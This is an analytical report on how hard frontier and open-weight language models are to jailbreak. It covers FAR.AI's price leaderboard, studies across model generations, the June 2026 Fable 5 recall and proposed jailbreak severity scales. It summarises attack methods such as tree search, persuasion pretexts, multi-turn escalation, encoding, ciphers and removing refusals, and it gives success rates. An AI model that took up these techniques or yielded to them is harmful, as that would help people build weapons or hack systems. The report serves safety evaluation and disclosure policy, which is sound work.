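The red-teamer's 500 attacks did much better than the random ones on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Grok 4.5, 385 (77%) were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 231 (46%) were, compared with 1.8%. Each model was weak in much the same domains under both searches, so the red-teamer mostly exploited weaknesses that random combinations had already exposed. All 500 attacks failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

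Safeguards were strongest in biology, which fits AISI's finding that companies defend it most heavily. But the judge's errors may have exaggerated the difference. It missed a third of the successful biology answers in the hand-checked sample. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score 67%, below the 75% threshold. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the judge also missed 27% of successes on explosives, and the search still found universal jailbreaks in that domain.

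Newer models were not always safer. The red-teamer's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and its total under random search was higher. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strong models, had no universal jailbreaks in any domain.

FAR.AI used these attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must not give reliable, usable help with these weapons or with hacking in response to any known or easily found version of the attacks. FAR.AI recommends that developers put separate filters on requests and answers, monitor the model's reasoning and internal signals, train the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and test combinations of attacks as well as single ones. Other companies already use these defences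 in their products, so a developer whose model fails the standard has known remedies.

Strong defences take time to build. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT Agent that July. These defences also block some legitimate requests, which the price of a jailbreak doesn't measure.

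### Newer commercial models

The July results are already out of date for some companies, and FAR.AI plans to add new models to the leaderboard as they come out. In August, the security company F5 (2026) reported that its own security ranking also placed Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last when the two models were added. A later version of that ranking, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, has Grok 4.7 High in third place. F5's test differs from FAR.AI's, but this result is a good reason not to assume that newer Grok models are as easy to break as Grok 4.5.

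Google's newer models may have improved too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's guardrails. For Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical weapons. These figures can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, because a 5.7% average could come from one attack that nearly always works or from many that rarely work.

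### Models that anyone can download

The four models on the leaderboard run only on their developers' terms. FAR.AI tested open-weight models separately, and they did much worse.

In May 2026, Struppek and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It refused every harmful request when they asked directly. They tried three attacks, which succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain, including terrorism and hacking. The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work and required no expertise in machine learning. The 15-minute attack reused the public jailbreak for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

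Struppek and colleagues ran these attacks through DeepSeek's own online service. DeepSeek could still add filters to that service, as Anthropic and OpenAI do to theirs, but a published jailbreak keeps working indefinitely on downloaded copies of its models.

FAR.AI exploited this weakness itself, using a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write the hundreds of realistic harmful requests it needed for the leaderboard. When it asked other models to rate the requests, commercial ones often refused, so it switched to open-weight models.

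Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows the same gap between direct requests and attacks. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly and with as many as 99.4% when they used a short, reusable piece of text. The 99.4% figure is the highest result, so the average may be lower. Testing with only direct requests would have made the model look very safe.

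People who download a model can also remove its refusals, which makes jailbreaks unnecessary. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI in West Point's journal *CTC Sentinel*, describes these "abliterated" models as having almost no guardrails left. *Illusory Safety* (2025) showed that retraining could remove the guardrails from the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from an open-weight DeepSeek model. A company can at least close or monitor the retraining service it offers customers.

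A developer can also make the model itself less dangerous before releasing it. Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before the planned release of its weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A jailbreak can't unlock a skill that the model lacks, so this protection could last longer than trained refusals. But someone with enough data and computing power could try to train the skill back in, and attackers can still use older models that Moonshot has not weakened.

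### The weakest model that can do the job

FAR.AI argues that if one model refuses an attacker, they will probably try others. If so, the price of misuse for a given task is the lowest cost of getting past the guardrails of any model good enough to do it.

For a hacking task that all four models on the leaderboard can do, Grok 4.5 is the cheapest of the four to jailbreak, at $206 by FAR.AI's fuller estimate. If its developer fixed it completely, attackers could move to Gemini 3.1 Pro and pay $581. If Google then fixed Gemini too, the price would rise to more than $14,200, but only for tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro can't do. For tasks DeepSeek can do, an attacker would need 15 minutes and a jailbreak from social media.

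So better guardrails on Fable 5 would not raise the lowest price of this task. They make a difference for tasks that only the best-defended models can do. A company can therefore spend heavily on guardrails and get excellent test results, but have little effect on many common crimes.

Switching models takes some money and effort. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most people would have to rent hardware or use an online service. Renting access is cheap. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's price as $2 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the model reads and $10 per million that it writes. An attacker also has to know which models are easy to break, and each attempt on a commercial service may lead to a ban. Some people will give up after a refusal or two. FAR.AI doesn't estimate how many, and its tests can't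 measure this, but criminals' own chat logs show that some move to models without guardrails.

Sharing a jailbreak lowers the price per person further. If finding one for Fable 5 cost $14,200 and the finder shared it with 1,000 people before Anthropic noticed, the cost would be $14.20 per person. Criminal services already resell access to jailbroken models.

How capable a model a criminal needs depends on the target. In a joint test, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot developed K3.1 Pro, attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to results on the website of NIST, the US standards agency. Its guardrails also didn't stop it from helping to develop working exploits. It got through the whole network at least once,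 and the two agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access, as TechInformed reported. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run corporate network would be much harder to attack. A criminal may therefore have little need for Fable 5 to break into a small business, but might need it to break into a bank.

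How strong a model an attacker needs also depends on the attacker's skill. An experienced hacker can use a weaker model for the tedious parts and do the difficult ones by hand, while a beginner needs a stronger model because it has to do nearly everything. Strong guardrails on the best models could therefore hold back beginners more than experts, at least on difficult tasks.

### How much time strong guardrails buy

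The best argument for guarding the most capable models heavily is that it gives defenders time. When a commercial model first becomes able to do something dangerous, no open-weight model can match it. Until one can, the commercial model's guardrails may keep the new ability away from most attackers while defenders use the model to find and fix weaknesses. This interval is called an "adaptation buffer".

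AISI found that the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well at hacking as commercial models released four to seven months earlier, according to findings quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026). Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The newer figure comes from 70 tests of specific hacking skills. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The gap was somewhat larger on long, multi-step attacks.

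The gap in general ability looks smaller. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Willison notes that no open-weight model had come so close to the best commercial ones before. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, compared with 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Commercial developers have released stronger models since then, and these scores do not measure hacking ability, which Moonshot deliberately weakened in its model. But they suggest that the buffer could be much shorter in fields where a developer does not weaken its model.

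Four to seven months is enough time to find and fix many software flaws, but not for a hospital or small company that takes a year to install updates. Developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment can take years, so the same buffer helps much more against hacking than against a biological weapon, even though AI companies' safeguards are strongest for biology.

The buffer can also end before an open-weight model catches up. If a jailbreak for the leading model spreads and the company doesn't notice, anyone who has it gets the new ability at once. The same happens if a competitor releases an equally capable commercial model with weak guardrails. In July 2026, two of the four commercial models on FAR.AI's leaderboard cost less than $300 to break. In either case, the company can still repair or withdraw its model, so the damage is more limited than with a downloaded one.

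Defenders need access to the model to use the time, and strict guardrails hinder them too. Anthropic's trusted partners can use Mythos 5 instead, but a small company that isn't among them has to wait for someone else to find its weaknesses and send it a fix.

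## Studies that compare older and newer models, and why they disagree

FAR.AI's prices are mostly useful for comparing models that were on sale at the same time. To see whether guardrails are getting stronger, researchers can also run the same attacks on an older model and its successor. Several teams have published such comparisons, or data that allow them, with opposite results. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of attacks, and much of the rest from how often each model refuses.

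### Published attacks on successive models

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 harmful questions, ten in each of six categories, and disguised each one 11 times, using a different published attack method each time. (This is not the Huang of the 2023 Llama 2 comparison.) They sent the 660 attacks to four of Meta's Llama models and eight of OpenAI's GPT models, and counted an attack as successful only when the model completely answered the original question. The attacks succeeded less often against newer models, most clearly within each company's series.

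Part of that decline may come from how the team built the attacks. The team generated them with Llama-2-7B or GPT-4o-mini, and some methods adjust an attack's wording until it works on a particular model. Attacks fitted to an old model have an advantage against old models, so newer models could look better defended than they are.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attacks on ten models from 2023 to 2025 and reports the success rate for every pair. The average was 59.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 23.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini, but the drop varied widely by attack. One automated search succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never on o1-mini. Another attack, which hides the request inside a harmless-looking task, succeeded 83% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 79.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% on o1-mini.

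Xu and colleagues describe a leap in robustness among the latest models, but their table shows one only for some companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, from 2025, averaged 61.8%, slightly worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023. The test questions had been public since early 2024, so Xu and colleagues also checked whether newer models did well only because developers had trained them on those questions. They concluded that this could not explain the whole improvement. Developers could also have trained against the attack methods, which were just as public.

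### Prompts written by people

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, found that attacks succeeded more often against newer models from the two best-known American developers. The three work at Appen, which supplies AI training data. They had 26 professional red-teamers write 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half were plain text, and the other half made the same requests with the help of an image. They sent all the prompts to four models and later to their successors, one message at a time. Human raters scored the answers for harm on a five-point scale, giving 82,256 ratings.

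| Older and newer model | All prompts | Text only | With image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% |

In these figures, which come from the paper's appendix, OpenAI's increase came entirely from prompts with images. The main text gives much lower rates for some of the older models, including 4.3% instead of 30% for GPT-4o on text alone. If the lower figures are right, GPT-5 was worse on text as well. Both versions show the overall rise for GPT and Claude.

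Seventeen people rated the older models' answers, and 12 rated the newer models' answers. If the second group was stricter, every newer model would look worse than it should, but that can't be the whole explanation because the French company Mistral's Pixtral and Alibaba's Qwen improved under the same 12 raters. A more likely cause is that the newer GPT and Claude models refused outright much less often than their predecessors, so more of their responses could contain something harmful.

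### Three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the red-team study in which iterative attacks on Fable 5 mostly succeeded early, also compares three generations of models. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in one round, and the newer Fable 5.1 some months later, on the same 7,826 harmful requests. An open-weight model without guardrails wrote the attacks. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed.

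Two methods ran at full scale against all three models. In tree search, the attacking model tries several wordings and develops the promising ones further. In persuasion, the model rewrites the request once, using a pretext such as professional authority, and gets no feedback.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
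| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Attack success rates halved with one release and tripled with the next. The type of request mattered as much as the release. For hacking, the combined rate was 9.24% on Opus 4.8, 0.28% on Fable 5 and 1.17% on Fable 5.1, so most of the improvement lasted. For fraud and other economic crime, Fable 5.1 had the highest rate of the three, at 13.52%, and for psychological manipulation, attacks on it succeeded 45.6% of the time. But for requests concerning the abuse or exploitation of children, tree search succeeded about half as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5.

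The attacking model changed between rounds, which is a flaw in the comparison. A version of Qwen3-32B attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while a version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B attacked Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised success by a similar factor for both methods, whereas success rose about eighteenfold for persuasion and less than twofold for tree search.

That argument is weaker than it looks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's success as an attacker correlates more closely with its scores in subjects such as psychology than with its scores in science and mathematics. The newer Qwen model could therefore have improved at persuasion in particular. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so. Until someone does, the claim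 that Fable 5.1 is weaker than Fable 5 is plausible, but the size of the difference is unknown.

### One message or several

In May 2026, Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a test of 15 closed models. The test used 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could rephrase after a refusal, adopt a role or escalate gradually. Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% with single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% in longer conversations.

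The ranking changed too. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.1% with one prompt to 73.4% over several turns, and GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% to 24.7%. Amazon's Nova Micro, which did worst with single prompts, fell from 64.9% to 30.9%.

The drop for Nova Micro is odd, because an attacker who can send several messages should do at least as well as one who can send only one. The two sets of attacks must therefore differ in other ways, such as the requests, the wording or what counts as one attack. On average, nearly five of the multi-turn attacks came from the same conversation. Conley and Chang show convincingly that a good score on one test does not guarantee a good score on the other, but the gap between the two scores does not cleanly measure what the extra turns add.

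The study presents its results as a snapshot, but its sample includes some successive models. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the attack success rate fell from 4.7% to 2.7% with single prompts. Over several turns it went from 23.5% to 24.7%, which is well within the noise for about 470 attacks per model. Whether a study finds progress at OpenAI can therefore depend on which kind of attack it tests. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did better than the older Nova Lite on both tests, with attack success falling from 63.6% to 34.1% on single prompts and from 28.9% to 7.9% over several turns.

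### Why the results point in different directions

Developers can train against published attacks until those attacks rarely work, as Franco's study shows. It included fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, splitting it into pieces or wrapping it in a ready-made role. In 46,956 attempts on each model, these succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. A benchmark of such attacks would make jailbreaks look nearly solved. *JailMeter* relies on published methods, which helps explain why its trend is so favourable. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports a similar pattern on GPT-5.6 Sol, where older attacks failed or were blocked while a newer one still worked some of the time.

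New capabilities also create new weaknesses. Disguising a request in a complicated way works only if the model can follow the instructions, and Huang and colleagues found that some attacks failed on small models because the models couldn't. In Xu and colleagues' data, an attack that makes the model converse in a cipher succeeded 9.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 42.5% on the much more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It almost never worked on o1-mini, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily have this weakness.

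More capable models also give better answers once jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested Claude models on science questions using 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score under the jailbreaks, often because it failed to decode the disguised question, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. A judge that counts only complete and correct answers will therefore record more successes against the more capable model, even if both models are equally likely to comply. Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% in a preliminary experiment with a longer task.

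Refusals have the opposite effect on the results. When a developer makes its model less quick to refuse, some harmful requests get through along with the innocent ones. This probably explains much of the change between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in Ford and colleagues' test. In Franco's study, tree search did almost equally well against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on the attempts they answered, so Fable 5 resisted that method better mostly because it answered less often. A refusal is still a failed attack, so the success rate across all attempts is the better measure of protection. The rate among answered attempts helps explain why the overall rate changed. Refusals can't explain the persuasion results, where the gap remained about as wide among answered attempts.

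The choice of judges and models also adds noise. Huang and colleagues tested eight existing judging methods on answers that people had labelled, and accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%. If Franco had required only one of the five judges to call an answer harmful, Opus 4.8 would have scored slightly worse than Fable 5.1. *JailMeter* covers two companies, and its favourable trend might have been flatter if it had included DeepSeek and Alibaba. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, acknowledges that such choices could also have influenced results in earlier versions of its test.

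None of these studies tested a complete product. Conley and Chang tested models without the filters and instructions that an application normally adds, and Franco expects these to make attacks succeed less often in practice. A company can therefore make its chatbot much harder to misuse while the underlying model's score stays the same. A single setting can also affect the results more than a generation of training. When Conley and Chang switched on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of attacks spread over several turns fell from 88.3% to 43.5%.

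### Fixed attacks and current attacks

An invented example shows how success can fall and rise at the same time. Suppose a company releases one model a year. Attacks A and B are already public in 2024, C appears in 2025 and D in 2026. All the figures in this table are made up:

| | 2024 model | 2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 60% | 20% | 2% |
| Attack B | 40% | 10% | 4% |
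| Attack C | not yet invented | 65% | 15% |
| Attack D | not yet invented | not yet invented | 70% |
| Average of A and B | 50% | 15% | 3% |
| Best attack available that year | 60% | 65% | 70% |

A researcher who wrote a benchmark in 2024 and reran it every year would see the attack success rate fall from 50% to 3%, while an attacker who kept up with new methods would see it rise from 60% to 70%. Both would be right, because the company fixed A and B and nearly fixed C, but each time someone found another method that worked.

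*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences that other researchers had proposed against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against a fixed list of old attacks or a generic automated one. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences had let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but an automated search tailored to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. A low score on old attacks is therefore poor evidence of security. The results don't show that every deployed model is as easy to break, because these were mostly single defences from research papers, not the layered systems that large companies run, and the attackers had generous computing budgets.

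Zhu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tested Anthropic's classifier, which is in commercial use, with 25 harmful biology requests disguised by various jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks almost never evaded it, but an automated search aimed at the classifier itself got 92% to 100% of the requests through, depending on the model, with hardly any loss in answer quality. An average over all the jailbreaks would have hidden this result.

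The attacker's skill also has to keep up with the target's. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that success depends on the gap in general ability between the two. Attack success declined slowly as the target approached the attacker's level and dropped sharply once the target moved ahead. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their ability predicted, probably because Meta had put more effort into safety training. If a tester keeps the same attacking model for years, its success will tend to fall even without any special work on guardrails. Switching to a stronger attacking model can offset that decline, and criminals can upgrade in the same way as new open-weight models are released.

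The best attack available each year is therefore the right series for judging whether models are becoming easier or harder to bypass, provided that testers get the same time and money every year. In the example, if attack A took an afternoon to find and attack D took a specialist team three months, the 2026 model is much better protected against most people, even though the bottom row of the table has gone up. AISI's timings come closest to the right measurement, and they show that bypassing the best-defended models, for the best-defended kinds of request, now takes much more effort.

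A fixed set of attacks shows only whether older methods still work. That is useful to know when attackers copy a prompt from a forum and give up if it fails. Neither series measures how many bypasses happen in real use, which also depends on how many people try and how quickly a working method reaches them.

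## The Fable 5 recall of June 2026

In June 2026, a single reported jailbreak led Anthropic to take Fable 5, its best public model, offline for almost three weeks. The model was among the hardest to jailbreak in independent tests, and no criminal is known to have used the reported method. The US government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed scale for measuring this.

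### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9. In the month before the launch, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the guardrails.

Within days, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its guardrails should have stopped it from looking for. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that US officials also heard of jailbreaks by several other companies.

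At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

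*US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that the order appears to be the first from Washington to force a commercial AI product offline. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it an escalation in the use of export controls. An export control is an odd tool for dealing with a jailbreak, because if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the model would have stayed available to every American, including criminals, with the flaw still in it.

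On June 26, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may be too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8.

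The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the guardrails from before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers had a high opinion of the earlier guardrails, which had not satisfied the department on June 12.

### The dispute over severity

Anthropic objected on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the bypass method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the guardrails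 before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

On June 30, the company disclosed that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. By then it had tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in the report, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit.

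That is good evidence that the demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the method could do. Someone using the same method on harder code might have found flaws that Kimi K2.7 would miss. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't mention anyone trying the method on harder targets.

The exploit also seems to conflict with Anthropic's own rules. The company called the finding a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. But Anthropic's list of uses, published after the model's return, classes writing exploits as "high-risk dual use", a category that Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. The two descriptions are compatible only if Anthropic doesn't count a simple demonstration as writing an exploit.

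The government has given few reasons in public. Anthropic says the letter contained no details of the security concern, and that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. CNAS reports that the administration described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the Commerce Department stepped in because Anthropic did not patch the flaw and take Fable 5 offline at once.

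The best argument for the government's caution is Anthropic's own statement that the underlying model, Mythos 5, can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 uses the same model, so a bypass of its guardrails could matter more than a similar bypass of a weaker model's. Officials who had heard of a bypass on a Friday afternoon, and did not yet know how extensive it was, had some reason to assume the worst.

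Anthropic replied that this standard would stop nearly every new release, because every guardrail in the industry has narrow jailbreaks. AISI's results support that reply. Its testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, a worse result than anything Anthropic has acknowledged for Fable 5, but the government did not take GPT-5.5 offline.

The claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak needs qualification. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in its Fable 5 documentation that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and had within days extended it to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic counts a jailbreak as universal only if it unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, so AISI's method was presumably narrower. It would still have exposed a considerable weakness, since it worked for the kind of long task that a real attack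 requires.

Ben Hayum, writing for CNAS, argues that the government should have had a standing process for judging how severe the jailbreak was. He doesn't judge who was right about its severity. Under his process, CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models. Only then would they choose a response, which could range from a patch, through identity checks on users, to a complete shutdown. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic said on June 12 that GPT-5.5 and other models could find the same flaws, but it didn't publish its fuller comparison, which also covered the exploit, until June 30. Hayum's process would have had government testers make their own comparison before responding.

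### Scoring a jailbreak

Software security has had such a scale for years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws so that companies know which ones to fix first. There had been earlier attempts to do the same for AI. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, gives weight to how many models and companies a jailbreak affects. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, calls Anthropic's proposal significant because it shows the leading AI companies reaching a conclusion that people who manage software flaws had reached long before.

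Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
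- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker who already has the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public method gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder is keeping confidential, gets 0.

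The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, but if capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The company can raise the provisional level but not lower it. It might raise it if the flaw will take a long time to fix, if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, or if a single output is alarming enough by itself.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would be CJS-0, because weaker public models could do everything in the demonstration. An official who believed the technique could find flaws that those models couldn't would score it above 0 for capability gain, and the other three axes would then count. The scale would have narrowed the dispute of June 12 without settling it. The remaining question would have been whether other models could do the same, which testers could answer in a few days.

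By contrast, a universal jailbreak for a model with Mythos-level abilities would get top marks on every axis and reach CJS-4 if it worked on the first try and anyone could find it online. If its finder reported it privately and kept it secret, it would lose the points for discoverability and might be rated lower, so posting a jailbreak can quickly raise its severity.

A universal jailbreak can still be rated CJS-0 if it works on a weak model and attackers can get the same help elsewhere. A narrow jailbreak can be serious if the one thing it gets the model to reveal is an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. Its breadth score would be 0, but the company could raise the level at its discretion.

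Measuring a jailbreak's severity against other available tools is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. But whenever a competitor releases a capable model with weak guardrails, or an open-weight model catches up, existing jailbreaks of every other model get lower severity scores, even though attackers can do more than before. A fall in average severity scores would therefore be poor evidence that guardrails were improving.

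Adding the scores is also debatable. A public, easy and broad jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly can score about as high as a secret one that helps them a lot. Multiplying the scores would treat every axis as necessary for harm, as the draft already does when the capability gain is 0. But it would also give a score of 0 to any dangerous jailbreak that its finder kept confidential, and the company might then delay fixing it.

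CNAS proposes its own four criteria, one of which, "depth", is missing from Anthropic's draft. Depth distinguishes jailbreaks that work for a single answer from those that hold up over a conversation or over a long task that the model carries out by itself. AISI needed hours for a single-answer jailbreak of Fable 5 and days for one that held up over a long task, which suggests that the distinction is worth making.

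In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style rating that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes. A universal jailbreak has a broader scope than a narrow one by definition, but the narrow one may be easier to deploy and may unlock a more dangerous capability.

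### Who learns of a jailbreak first

A company with its own security researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak, and the government heard about it. It is less clear when Anthropic learned of it. CNAS's account implies that Anthropic had a chance to fix the jailbreak before the order came. Anthropic said that evening only that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

Most people who find jailbreaks don't work for a company like Amazon. Longpre and Appel (2025) argued in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. They blamed a lack of legal protection and of any system for passing reports on.

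The options for reporting jailbreaks had improved only a little by August 2026. Writing from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to do so. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, each company requires researchers to be accepted into its programme and sign a confidentiality agreement first. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that it has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

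In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Companies may stay silent in such cases for legal reasons, because a record that they knew of a danger could later be used against them in court. Adam Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has contacts at most of the large developers, and they listen to its findings, but they dispute how serious those findings are and decide for themselves when to act.

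The recall changed this only at Anthropic, and only for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The company opened a public channel for reporting such jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anyone can submit one, unpaid and without a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure, because Anthropic's channel for weapons jailbreaks remains closed even though those could do more harm.

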